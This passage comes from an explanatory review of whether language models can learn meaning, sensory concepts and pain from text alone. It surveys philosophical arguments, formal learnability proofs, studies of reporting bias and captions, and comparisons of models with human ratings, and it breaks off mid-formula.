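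Jackson's change of mind is a more serious objection to the strong claim about text. In his *Postscript on Qualia*, he wrote that the knowledge argument fails because, in our world, one could in principle deduce the redness of red things from enough physical information. If he is right, a good enough reasoner might need only a full enough description. But nobody has carried out the deduction, and the descriptions people have written are much less complete than Mary's. People blind from birth, who learn about colour largely from conversation, are the closest thing to a real test.

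### Pain, and talk about pain

Jackson's list of what physical information leaves out begins with "the hurtfulness of pains". A model trained only on text could still learn a great deal about pain, including which nerve fibres carry the signals, that a kidney stone hurts more than a paper cut, and that people often describe nerve pain as burning or tingling. It could also apply this knowledge to new cases, as doctors do with pains they have never had. For example, it could warn someone that a sore, swollen calf after a long flight needs urgent attention.

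Text would not give the model a state that injury causes and that the model then tries to end, or a memory of one. In the terms used for boiling, its knowledge of pain could be usable in new cases and organised by rules without being tied to experience.

Whether a model knows about pain and whether it feels pain are separate questions. Good advice about a burn is evidence that a model knows something about burns, but a model's statement that it is hurting is weak evidence that it feels pain. In 1958, the philosopher Herbert Feigl imagined a Martian who lacked compassion and piety but could predict everything people would say and do at a ceremony for the war dead. The Martian could produce a moving speech without feeling the emotions it expressed. Next-token prediction trains a model for much the same task, on text in which people often describe their feelings.

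The general point is about probability. Evidence supports a hypothesis only if the evidence is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false:

odds of feeling, given the talk = prior odds × P(talk if the model feels) ÷ P(talk if it does not).

A model trained on human writing would probably talk fluently about feelings whether or not it had them, so the talk hardly changes the odds that it does. In 2022, Google's chatbot LaMDA conversed so well that Blake Lemoine, one of the company's engineers, declared it a person, but a system trained to continue conversations would be expected to talk that way. A model's denials are no more informative if its developers trained it to make them. Talk about feelings would be better evidence if the system had never read any, or if researchers could trace the talk to an internal state that functioned as pain does.

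Much more evidence supports a person's report of pain than a language model's. People have nerves and brains similar to their listeners', and they cried when hurt as babies, before they could talk. Jackson argued in 1982 that the hurtfulness of a pain might cause none of the behaviour that follows, because events in the brain could cause both the feeling and the behaviour. Even then, someone's "ouch" would be a good sign of pain, because the word and the feeling would have the same cause. There is no similar reason to expect the two to occur together in a language model.

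### Shallow and deep understanding in the brain

*What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shallow from deep understanding in the human brain. The brain's language system, a set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds when people read, speak or listen to speech, but not when they do arithmetic or listen to music. Casto and colleagues argue that this system extracts only a shallow meaning, based on how people use words. For deep understanding, they argue, the brain has to pass the information on to other areas, which build a model of the situation. They call this process exportation.

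One of their examples is a sentence about a man who transfers wet glue from one piece of wood to another. A reader can follow the sentence without wondering how he did it. Someone who imagines the scene in detail has to decide whether he scraped the glue off with a knife or pressed the two pieces together.

The main evidence offered that the brain's language system is shallow is that it responds about as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a plausible sentence about walking a dog. It seems to detect that the words form a sentence, but not that the sentence makes no sense. Even severe damage to the brain's language areas can leave people's grasp of concepts intact.

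The evidence for exportation is good in one case, thinking about other people's minds. An area on the right side of the brain responds strongly when people read a story and work out what a character believes. It does not respond this way to a logically similar story about a physical representation, such as a photograph, but it does respond to silent films about what people are thinking. There is less evidence of exportation for reasoning about physical objects and places. For bodily movement, a well-known 2004 study found that reading "lick", "pick" and "kick" activated areas in or near those that control the mouth, arm and leg. Since then, some effects of this kind have turned out to depend heavily on the task, and others have failed to replicate. The evidence is therefore weak for the part of the proposal that would best support the idea that understanding needs a body.

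Casto and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to test, and they acknowledge that researchers have no agreed way to measure depth of understanding from behaviour. The hypothesis concerns where the brain processes information, not where the information came from. They note that people learn many facts through language and may store them outside the language system. They compare that system to early models such as GPT-2, but they also cite findings that some later models trained only on text developed separate parts for language and for other kinds of thinking. A text-only model might therefore do something like exportation internally. Casto and colleagues leave open whether AI systems need extra non-linguistic components for deep understanding.

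Tenenbaum is more sceptical about language models. He notes that mice have no language and brains about a thousandth the size of ours, yet they figure out how to move around and handle objects. Children also reason about the world before they can speak. Tenenbaum concludes that intelligence starts with the ability to model the world, which language then greatly extends, and that the AI industry has this order backwards. As evidence, he cites GPT-5.2's score of less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders, despite its perfect AIME score.

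An experiment by Tenenbaum and colleagues shows how words and non-verbal models might work together. They gave people written descriptions of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table and asked which colour would mostly fall off if someone bumped it. A language model turned each description into code for a physics simulation. The averaged results of running the simulations predicted people's answers almost as well as an earlier version that used pictures. This fits the idea that people answer by imagining the scene. But the simulator is a computer program, so somebody had written down the supposedly non-verbal part. Tenenbaum says that researchers wrote at least some of the code for such models by hand, and that how a mind or machine could write all of it for itself is an open problem.

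Tenenbaum also cites a January 2025 study by Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, in which models could name the colours of blocks in a picture but struggled to match people's judgements of whether the stack was stable. Those models had trained on images as well as text, so training on text alone can't explain their difficulty.

### What language models suggest about language

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, agrees with Browning and LeCun that language leaves out most of the detail, but he sees this as an advantage. By his estimate, a 15-second video of someone stealing a bicycle takes about 12 million bits to store, while the words "your bicycle has been stolen" take about 200. For someone who only wants to know whether they can ride home, nearly everything in the video is irrelevant. Text is also easier to predict than video, because there are far fewer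 possible next words than possible next frames.

Rothschild thinks this explains why, in his view, the only AI systems that reason well across many subjects are those trained extensively on language. Other systems recognise faces or play Go superbly but do little else. One thing that would prove him wrong, he says, is a system that learned from video without any language and could continue new videos in ways that made physical and social sense. When he made light edits in May 2026, he judged that newer systems had not changed the basic argument.

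One of Rothschild's examples is less convincing than he suggests. He asked GPT-4o what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It replied that the roll would start to roll towards the lower side, which Rothschild calls cogent. But neither the question nor the answer mentioned which way up the roll was, and if it was standing on its end, it would probably have stayed where it was. As with the glue, someone who pictured the scene would have had to decide how the roll was placed.

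Rothschild is cautious about drawing conclusions about people from the success of language models. The models get the useful abstractions ready-made from human writers, who have already divided the world into objects, people and causes. Infants and animals reason about such things without words, so language probably reflects many of these divisions rather than creating them. Language models can therefore do without experience of their own partly because their training text draws on the experience of the people who wrote it.

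### Traces in text

The main reply to Browning and LeCun is that non-verbal knowledge can still leave traces in what people write. Piantadosi and Hill reply to Bender and Koller in a similar way. For example, people who can see that a stack of boxes is about to fall also write accident reports, physics problems and advice on loading vans. Durt and two colleagues accept part of this reply. They hold that models can produce such human-like text because common patterns of language use contain much, though not all, of meaning.

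The reply also weakens the first step of the essay. A computer can store any picture or recording as a list of numbers, and people already write down drawings as coordinates and music as notation. So symbols can represent any shape or movement. Text is limited by what people take the trouble to write down, and in how much detail. This is a good reason to believe the weak claim, that text supplies some concepts incompletely or inefficiently, but not the strong one. What an experience feels like may be an exception, since it is unclear whether any list of numbers would convey it.

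A trace is useful only if people's writing varies with the fact and a reader can separate that variation from everything else that affects what people write. Gravity easily meets both conditions, because it affects nearly every story in which somebody drops something. Polanyi's example of a familiar face usually does not. Thousands of people may recognise a village postman, but if none of them has described his face in detail, a reader cannot learn from their writing what it looks like.

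Surfing is somewhere in between. Surfers write about when to stand up and where to put their weight, and engineers write about how boards move through water. But staying on the board means responding to signals from a particular wave and a particular body, and no book contains those in advance. Someone who had read everything about surfing would still fall off at first, though they might learn faster than someone who had read nothing.

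## Mathematical limits on recovering meaning from text

A proof that text is, or isn't, enough to learn meaning from must specify what the learner sees and what it has to be able to do afterwards. Several groups have done this, and they reach different conclusions largely because they set the learner different tasks.

The oldest proofs are about grammar. In 1967 E. Mark Gold considered a learner who sees an endless stream of correct sentences, never finds out which sentences are incorrect, and has to identify the language they come from, where a language is a set of permitted strings. Gold showed that no method is guaranteed to succeed in general. Kleinberg and Mullainathan later studied an easier task, in which the learner only has to produce new correct sentences. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) explains that this is possible for any list of candidate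 languages, although identifying the right one mostly isn't.

A toy case shows how both results can hold. Suppose the "sentences" are whole numbers, and the hidden rule permits either every number or every number except one. If 17 hasn't come up yet, it may be forbidden or it may come up later, so no method is guaranteed to settle on the right rule. But a learner who always answers with a number larger than any it has seen will eventually get past the forbidden one and make no mistakes after that. A learner can therefore produce faultless output without having found the rule. This doesn't show that language models work this way. For one thing, the original setting lets the learner remember everything it has seen, and *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) points out that neither people nor current models do.

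### A learner that can ask which expressions are equal

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied meaning rather than grammar. They started from Bender and Koller's example of learning a programming language from code alone, where unit tests reveal what some functions return. Their learner has something better than any collection of tests, because it can choose any two expressions and any surrounding code, and is always told correctly whether the two have the same value there.

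The learner must use a finite number of these questions to write a description of each expression. A second program then takes the descriptions of two expressions and a context, and must determine whether the expressions are equal in that context, without asking further questions or ever being wrong. Merrill and colleagues call this emulating the meaning of the language.

A learner can identify expressions with the same value in any language where an expression's value is the same wherever it appears, a property called strong transparency. In ordinary arithmetic, "2 + 6" is 8 in every sum that contains it. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals "2 + 6", and records the position of the first match. The first match for "9 − 1" is the same string, so the learner records the same position. The search always ends because "2 + 6" is itself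 on the list.

This method fails when an expression's value can depend on its context. Merrill and colleagues built a family of short programs, each of which checks whether a number *n* is less than *M* and prints the result. The number *n* is written in the program and varies between programs. *M* is secret, and is either some fixed number or infinity. The learner must tell, for every *n*, whether the check comes out true.

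Suppose the learner asks about values of *n* up to a million and the check is true every time. *M* could be infinite or 1,000,001. The learner would write the same descriptions in both cases, yet the right answers differ for *n* = 2,000,000. However many questions it asks, its descriptions will be wrong for some value of *M*.

Shifting meanings are only part of the reason for this failure. The proof also depends on an unlimited range of cases. If *n* could not exceed a million, the learner could find out all it needed about *M* with about 20 questions, by repeatedly halving the range. The learner must also never make a mistake, but nobody understands a human language that perfectly.

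Letting the learner run the programs wouldn't help either, because each run would reveal only whether *n* is less than *M*, which a question already reveals. So the obstacle in this example is that a finite amount of evidence can't settle an infinite number of cases, and that would be just as true of evidence from outside text. Merrill and colleagues sketched an English version ("There is a number. *n* is less than it.") and expected natural language to be harder than code, but they said they had proved nothing about natural languages.

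Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on actual models in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*. They trained a small GPT-2-type model on 819 million equations between logical formulas, such as "(true and false) = (false or false)", and never showed it a formula next to the plain word "true" or "false". A probe of the model's internal activity could then tell with 98.8% accuracy whether two new formulas had the same value, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then changed the language so that "not true" in one part of a formula could reverse the meaning of "true" in another. Accuracy fell to about 80%, still well above chance.

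The model's success also depended on which equations the data included. When the researchers left out equations of the form *a* = *a* and never included both *a* = *b* and *b* = *a*, the probe did no better than chance.

English is not strongly transparent either. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" name the same man, but Lois Lane can believe that Superman is a hero without believing it of Clark Kent. Wu and colleagues found no sign that GPT-2 or BERT, both now very old models, represented this difference.

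### What a speaker meant by one message

In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) asked how often a listener who has only a speaker's words can tell what the speaker meant. They call the intended meaning *M* and the utterance *U*. The context *C* is everything else that the speaker and listener share, including where they are, who they are and what they said earlier.

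Uncertainty is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. H(*M*|*U*) is the average uncertainty about the meaning for someone who knows the utterance and nothing else. It splits into two parts:

H(*M*|*U*) = H(*M*|*U*,*C*) + I(*M*;*C*|*U*)

The term H(*M*|*U*,*C*) is the uncertainty that would remain even for a listener who knew the context. The term I(*M*;*C*|*U*) is the uncertainty that the context would remove.

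Someone in a shared flat might be offering to get the door, the phone, the bill or a lost ball. They say "I'll answer it." The words rule out the bill and the ball but leave the door and the phone equally likely, so H(*M*|*U*), the uncertainty about the meaning given the words, is one bit. Everyone in the flat heard whether the doorbell or the phone rang, so for them the context supplies that whole bit.

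Cheng and Cotterell's theorem turns this leftover uncertainty into a ceiling on accuracy. If there are *k* possible meanings, the probability *p* of guessing the right one satisfies

*p* ≤ 1 − [H(*M*|*U*) − h(*p*)] / log₂(*k* − 1)

where h(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. Because *p* is on both sides, one has to look for the largest value that fits. The proof relies on a standard result called Fano's inequality, and on the fact that processing a message can't add information about the speaker that the message didn't contain. The ceiling therefore holds for a model of any size, trained on any amount of data.

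With four possible meanings and one bit of leftover uncertainty, the ceiling on a listener's accuracy is about 0.81. A listener choosing between the door and the phone also has one bit of uncertainty, but will be right only half the time. The ceiling is higher because the formula allows for the most favourable way of being one bit uncertain, in which one meaning has an 81% chance and the other three share the rest equally. Even the best possible listener may therefore fall well short of the ceiling.

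### Dropped pronouns and colour chips

Cheng and Cotterell first tested the theorem on artificial languages, where they could control how much each word revealed. Accuracy rose as the words became more informative but always stayed below the theorem's upper limit.

Cheng and Cotterell then used 904,996 short subtitles from Mandarin television. Mandarin speakers often drop a pronoun when the listener can work it out, so a person may say the equivalent of "have chewing gum?" to mean "do you have chewing gum?" The task was to identify which of 12 pronouns the speaker meant. About 80% of the subtitles contained the pronoun. A baseline that used the pronoun if it was present and otherwise guessed "I" scored 0.85, so it was right about roughly a quarter of the missing pronouns. The calculated ceiling was about 0.93. They trained small networks to predict the pronoun from the internal activity of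 six language models, and none of the six really improved on the baseline. Three of the models had been trained on images as well as text, though here they were given only the subtitle.

The ceiling of 0.93 might not hold for a model that reads whole sentences well enough. Cheng and Cotterell list 13 possible forms of utterance, the 12 pronouns and a gap, so the calculation appears to ignore all the other words in the subtitle. The models did see those words, which can help predict the pronoun. For example, a question about chewing gum is more likely to be about "you" than "I".

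The other test used 38,975 successful rounds of a game in which two people see the same three colour chips. One of them knows which chip is the target and describes it, for example as "darkish red", and the other clicks on a chip. The models received the description without the chips, and a network that took their activity as input predicted the target's position in a three-dimensional colour space with axes running from 0 to 1. Cheng and Cotterell counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.2 of the true colour. They put the ceiling on accuracy at 0.70, and every model scored below it.

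That ceiling is better treated as an estimate than a proved limit. The proof divides the colour space into cells and assumes that any guess within the tolerance lands in the same cell as the true colour, which is false for colours near the edge of a cell. The models in both experiments were small by 2026 standards, with 2 to 14 billion weights, and Cheng and Cotterell say stronger ones might get closer to the ceilings.

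### From one message to a whole corpus

People would also do badly at these tasks. A native speaker of Mandarin who reads "have chewing gum?" on a slip of paper has to guess who is meant. Someone with perfect colour vision who reads "darkish red" can't say which of many dark reds the speaker was looking at. The theorem applies to people as well as language models, so a score below the ceiling isn't evidence that a reader lacks the concept of "you" or of red.

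Philosophers distinguish what an expression means in the language from what a speaker intends to communicate by using it on some occasion. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls these linguistic meaning and speaker meaning. Cheng and Cotterell chose to study speaker meaning, whereas the 2021 proof about equal expressions is most naturally read as being about linguistic meaning. The two often differ. A reader who finds the note "It's boiling" may not know whether the writer meant the soup or the weather, even if the reader knows everything in this report about vapour pressure.

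Cheng and Cotterell base a conclusion about learning on the claim that "what one cannot represent, one cannot learn". The claim is right about an individual message, since if nothing in a subtitle reveals who the speaker meant, no amount of training will extract it from that subtitle. But a model can learn what "you" means without resolving every case where the pronoun is missing, because most of the other subtitles include it.

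Much of what counts as context in the theorem is also text. Call the earlier words *T* and the rest of the context *R*. Then

I(*M*;*C*|*U*) = I(*M*;*T*|*U*) + I(*M*;*R*|*U*,*T*)

and a reader of the whole document has access to the first term on the right. If a novel says "The telephone rang. 'I'll answer it,' said Anna," the first sentence supplies the missing bit. Novelists write such sentences because their readers weren't in the room, and so do the authors of textbooks and letters. Television subtitles are close to the opposite extreme, since the viewer can see the picture, and the experiment removed the earlier dialogue as well.

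In principle, a similar theorem could set a limit on what a learner can find out about a concept from a corpus. It would use the uncertainty that remains about the concept given the entire corpus, in place of the uncertainty about a speaker's intention given a single utterance. Neither of the experiments with real language estimated the remaining uncertainty about a concept.

### Proofs that text is enough, under certain assumptions

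*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves a positive result about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat".

The analysis begins with speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. A speaker who has just said "I have two cats" is exactly as likely to add "I have a cat" as to repeat the first sentence, because anyone who believes the first also believes the second. If the second sentence did not follow from the first, some speakers would believe the first but not the second, and the pair would turn up less often than the repetition. A learner could therefore work out which sentences entail which from the frequencies of sentence pairs, without knowing what a cat is.

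Nobody talks like that, so Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen moved on to speakers who try to be informative without saying too much, as the philosopher Paul Grice thought people do. For these speakers, *x* entails *y* exactly when

p(*x*, *y*) / p(*x*, end) = p(*y*, *y*) / p(*y*, end)

where "end" means that the speaker stops. The left side compares adding *y* after *x* with stopping after *x*. The right side compares saying *y* twice with saying it once. The two sides are equal when *y* is as pointless after *x* as it is after itself.

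The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are exactly right, that speakers say what they believe, and that they gain nothing by repeating themselves. The first assumption is hard to meet. A learner that estimated the probabilities by counting would need about 10 billion sentences of text for four-word sentences, roughly what GPT-3 was trained on, and about ten million times as much for ten-word sentences. A language model can generalise instead of counting, but the formula depends on how often people say the same thing twice in a row, which is so rare that a model loses little by getting it wrong.

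Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the formula to real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. On standard collections of sentence pairs, it separated entailed sentences from others well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The theory implies that people avoid saying what already follows from what they have said, whereas the models gave entailed sentences a higher probability. In real writing, the researchers found that between 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences were entailed by the five before them. They estimated that Gricean speakers would produce fewer than one such sentence in 10,000, but real people repeat themselves, often to explain something.

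So the theory was right that entailment leaves a detectable pattern in text, though it was wrong about speakers. Models that predicted text better generally showed the pattern more clearly, as one would expect if they learned it from the data.

Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Limits for Learning with Language Models* that language models cannot learn entailment and consistency as formal semantics defines them. They focused on statements about every member of a class. The result is compatible with Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen's theorem, despite appearing to contradict it, because that theorem assumes a model that has already learned the right probabilities. Asher and colleagues infer that models will continue to operate without formal guarantees on such tasks, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't show how often a model will be wrong.

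A more ambitious positive result comes from Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*. They assume that hidden concepts, such as a topic or a sentiment, generate the words of a text. They then prove that an ideally trained next-token predictor will represent a text *x* approximately as

f(*x*) ≈ **A** · log p(*c*|*x*) + **b**

where p(*c*|*x*) lists how probable each combination of concepts is, given the text, and **A** and **b** are fixed numbers. In other words, the model's internal state is a fairly simple rearrangement of what the text implies about the concepts behind it.

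Among other technical conditions, the approximation requires that the text almost completely determine which concepts produced it. Whether text does this is disputed, and Cheng and Cotterell's subtitles don't. The theorem is more useful against the objection that predicting words is the wrong sort of training for learning concepts. Under these assumptions, if the information is in the text, a model trained on next-token prediction will learn it.

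*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) studies whether a machine could learn to translate between two languages without matched texts, even if the languages dealt with different subjects. It proves how much data this would take in two simplified models of language, and suggests that it may be feasible for animal communication if the animals' system is complex enough. But the reader of the translation already understands the language it is in, so this is closer to Harnad's decipherment of an ancient script than to learning a first language.

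Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also proved a general theorem that makes no assumption about how people talk. The probabilities of texts determine which sentences entail which if and only if, for every two interpretations of the language that disagree about entailments, some text would be more probable under one than under the other. The theorem gives no method for working out the entailments, and there may not be a practical one.

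It is also only about relations between sentences. A perfect reader of everything written on Putnam's Twin Earth before the discovery of chemistry could recover every entailment and still be unable to tell whether the books were about water or XYZ. The people who wrote the books could not have described the difference either, although they drank the liquid every day.

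## Studies of what writers leave out and what words fail to convey

Much of what is missing from real text is ordinary knowledge that people could easily write down but have no reason to, unlike the chemistry of water on Twin Earth. People may also know things that they can't put into words even when they try.

### Reporting bias

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme showed that how often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it happens, a mismatch they called reporting bias. Their evidence included counts from about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, in which "murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times. "Was late" appears 15 times as often as "was on time". Plane crashes come up more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle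 crashes in 2006.

They said the bias arises because writers leave out what readers already know or can work out, as Grice's account of conversation predicts, and because they write about what interests people.

The standard example is the banana. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is about 4.3 times as common as "yellow banana", as Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, reported. That ratio is the product of two others:

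green ÷ yellow in text = (green ÷ yellow in the world) × (chance of mentioning green ÷ chance of mentioning yellow)

Suppose nine in ten of the bananas people write about are yellow and the rest are green. The first ratio on the right is then 1/9, so writers must be about 39 times as likely to mention the colour of a green banana as that of a yellow one. A learner who knew this could correct for it, but one who only counted would conclude that bananas are usually green. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) similarly warns against treating a language model's word probabilities as the probabilities of events. The two would match only if events appeared in the training text in proportion to how often they happen.

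Text also contains evidence other than counts. Gordon and Van Durme pointed out that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do. A learner that has noticed that writers tend to name a colour when it is unexpected could also take "green banana" as a clue that bananas are usually another colour. Gordon and Van Durme also listed facts that hardly anyone states, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. But alibis in detective stories depend on that fact, so a reader might still infer it.

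### What models learned about colour

Early language models inferred some of what writers leave out. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that models judged how common unmentioned but ordinary things are better than raw counts from text did, but overestimated very rare things even more than the text did.

Paik and colleagues asked people how often 521 familiar objects come in each of 11 colours. Books named a colour for things like shirts about 20% of the time, but only 5.6% of the time for objects with one usual colour, such as carrots. GPT-2 and two other kinds of small text-only model chose the right colour for 34% to 43% of the one-colour objects. Picking the colour that most often came before the object's name in books was right 44% of the time. Training on images as well as text reduced the effect of reporting bias but did not remove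 it.

A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave the test to much larger text-only models. Given five sample answers, GPT-3 answered correctly for about 82% of the one-colour objects and Google's PaLM for about 81%. Without the samples, PaLM's score fell to 53%. Smaller versions of the same models did much worse even with samples, so size also helped.

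It is less clear how the large models did it. The counts covered only colour words that came just before the object, so they would have missed a sentence like "Bananas turn yellow as they ripen." The models may have inferred the usual colour or memorised longer passages that state it, as Liu and colleagues acknowledged. Either way, text contained enough information for a model to learn that bananas are yellow, although this doesn't mean the model had learned what yellow looks like.

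Reporting bias also makes omissions hard to interpret. Writers rarely mention that a postman breathed, because it is obvious, or that a postman walked through a wall, because it doesn't happen. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested 35 base models, trained only on next-token prediction, and found that their predictions did not reliably distinguish impossible events from merely improbable ones. The study tested only predictions, so some models might still have answered a direct question correctly.

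### Image captions

Even a model that learns from captioned pictures depends on what people chose to put in the captions. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied about two billion captions from the web and estimated that only 0.1% described where one thing was in relation to another, and that another 0.1% noted that something was absent from the picture. Someone captioning a photograph of a dog and a cat, for example, has no reason to add that there are no parrots.

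Models trained on this collection had to choose the true description of a picture from four that each contained the word "not". They scored between 11.5% and 13.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they tended to ignore the "not". Larger models and more captions barely improved the scores.

People supplied much more of the missing information when asked for it. When Kamath and colleagues had people caption 100 pictures under standard instructions, two captions said what was absent and two described what came before or after the scene. When the instructions asked for these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44, so the information was easy to put into words. Whether better captions would fix the models is less certain. Extra training on data with plenty of counting raised one model's counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%, while the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7%.

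The paper's title is too strong for some of its results. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, scored about 97% on the questions about position and about before and after, but only 65% on those with "not". OpenAI has not published the details of its training data, so the better scores could be due to scale, better data or both.

Models that learn from images can have the opposite problem with colour. In *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026), such models gave rules for when an object counts as having a colour, then judged recoloured objects. They broke their own rules most often for objects with a strong usual colour, even though the larger models could accurately estimate how much of the object was coloured. People followed their own rules about 80% of the time, whatever the object. These models seem to have learned the usual colours so well that this knowledge interferes with their judgement of the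 picture. Some models have not learned even the usual colours. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) found that the best models placed "banana" and "pumpkin" on a colour board about where people do, while some put "apple" and "toad" on the same blue square.

### Passing a concept from one model to another

Some knowledge may be hard to convey even when someone tries. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this with a guessing game between language models. One model receives a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and marks a set of texts yes or no. A second model sees 30 of the marked texts, but not the concept, and writes a rule that would explain the marks. The first model then applies that rule to new texts. The more closely the results match the marks it gives using the original concept, the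 more of the concept the rule conveys.

The match was measured in bits. If half the texts should be marked "yes", a perfect match is one bit. Across 449 concepts, the average was 0.036 bits for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.043 for Llama-3.3-70B, with each model playing both parts. With evenly split marks, 0.043 bits corresponds to about 62% agreement, compared with 50% for guessing, so most concepts were conveyed only weakly. One reason is that Llama marked every new text "no" for 121 of the concepts, which left the second model nothing to recover.

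The main study covered 1,270 concepts that people use to judge jokes, fiction, press releases, mathematical writing, peer reviews, news homepages, patents and public comments on regulations. Spangher and colleagues tracked 14 models with 1.2 billion to 73 billion weights. They describe the results in terms of transmission, but here they instead scored each model by how well its marks agreed with the consensus of the other models on the same texts. For comparison, the models also applied rules that a computer can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

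For 321 concepts, the scores levelled off at a height not clearly below that of the checkable rules. Many of these concepts concerned something in one place in the text, such as a punchline. Another 65 levelled off clearly below the checkable rules. Scores for the remaining 884 were still rising with the most capable models, often for concepts that depend on a whole text, such as whether a story's invented world is consistent. For nearly all of the 884, the data do not show where the scores will level off, so some may also have a low ceiling.

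A concept's place in this order had little to do with how much people write about it. How often the words in its name appeared in a large public collection of training text did not predict how capable a model had to be before its score on that concept rose sharply.

### The 65 concepts that levelled off

Of the 65, 23% concern identity or social groups, compared with 6% of the rest. Examples include a comedian's distinct persona and the ability to parody someone's voice. Spangher and colleagues connect these with what Harry Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, which depends on audiences, identities and communities. A person can recognise a face alone, which is Polanyi's example of tacit knowledge, but knowing which insults a group of friends will take as affection depends on the group. An outsider with a list of past insults might still misjudge a new one.

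Adding examples to the definition barely improved recovery, though examples might have conveyed this knowledge better than a definition if the models had it but could not produce it as a definition. Four marked texts raised recovery by about 0.006 bits on average in the two models described above and slightly lowered it in some others. Nine other ways of choosing or writing the examples did no better, and showing the second model 90 marked texts instead of 30 did not help either.

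OpenAI's GPT-5.6, a much more capable model, did not raise any of the 65 concepts above the threshold set by the checkable rules. But it also raised only one of the 65 comparison concepts that had not levelled off at a low score in the original study. GPT-5.6 was more accurate on the checkable rules than the strongest of the 14 models, yet it agreed less with the consensus, even on those rules. A model that understands a concept better than the other 14 can lose points for disagreeing with them. The result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.6 has reached a limit.

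Another test suggests that many of the 65 concepts had a simpler problem, which is that the texts were too short to show them. Forty-one of the concepts are about humour, and the models had judged them on short jokes from Reddit. A single short post can't contain a running joke or a persona that a comedian has kept up for years. When Spangher and colleagues switched to published humour pieces, Qwen2.5-14B's recovery rose by 0.066 bits on the levelling-off concepts that could be scored in both sets, about ten times the gain from examples. Recovery of the comparison concepts did not improve. Some concepts stayed flat, such as whether a joke would spread online, which depends on the audience as well as the text.

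The count of 65 concepts is also unstable. It became 12 or 273 with two other measures of the models' general capability. When Spangher and colleagues split the texts in half and repeated the analysis on each half, only 15 of the original 65 concepts levelled off at a low score both times. The finding that concepts about identity and social groups are more likely to level off at a low score is more believable than any particular concept's place on the list, though it also disappeared under some of the checks.

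People may do better with these concepts. Spangher and colleagues searched for published studies of how well people agree on each of the 65 concepts and found them for 37. People agreed at least moderately on 28 concepts, which is 76% of the 37 but only 43% of the full list. Some of the studies match the concepts only loosely. For comedy that draws on the performer's personal history, the closest study measured whether people agreed that forum posts revealed the writer's own medical condition. Most of the highest agreement came from trained coders using a fixed set of written definitions, which suggests that words can convey a good deal about these concepts to people who already share a background.

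Being able to communicate a rule is different from having the concept. A model might judge surprise endings perfectly and still fail at the guessing game, because the second model settles on a simpler rule that fits the same 30 texts. A model that wrongly treated every long joke as surprising would easily pass on its rule. In at least one case, models failed to apply the concept itself. Three of the models each wrote two examples of absurdist humour and two that were not absurdist, then marked all four as absurdist.

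Spangher and colleagues begin with Wittgenstein's question about why nobody can describe the aroma of coffee. But all 1,270 of their concepts are ways of judging texts, so the study did not test smell or the skilled movements that Browning and LeCun considered difficult to put into words.

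## Comparisons with people, and of models trained with and without images

Psychologists have asked thousands of people how strongly words involve smell, touch, movement and feeling. Researchers can ask a language model the same questions and see how closely its answers match people's. They can also compare models with people who lack a sense, since someone blind from birth has to learn about colour mostly from what others say.

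### Rating words by the senses and the body

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used two existing collections of ratings. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on features such as how pleasant, exciting, concrete or easy to picture they are. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience things through six senses, including sensation inside the body, and through movements of five parts of the body. A typical question was how much they experience "flower" by smelling. The two collections share 4,442 words.

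The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, all now several generations old. The researchers gave them nearly the same instructions as the human raters, but questions about the senses kept producing replies that the model had no body, so the researchers changed the wording from how much "you" experience a thing to how much "human beings" do.

To measure agreement, Xu and colleagues compared the order in which people and a model ranked the words on each feature. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which, if there are no ties, is

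ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / *n*(*n*² − 1)

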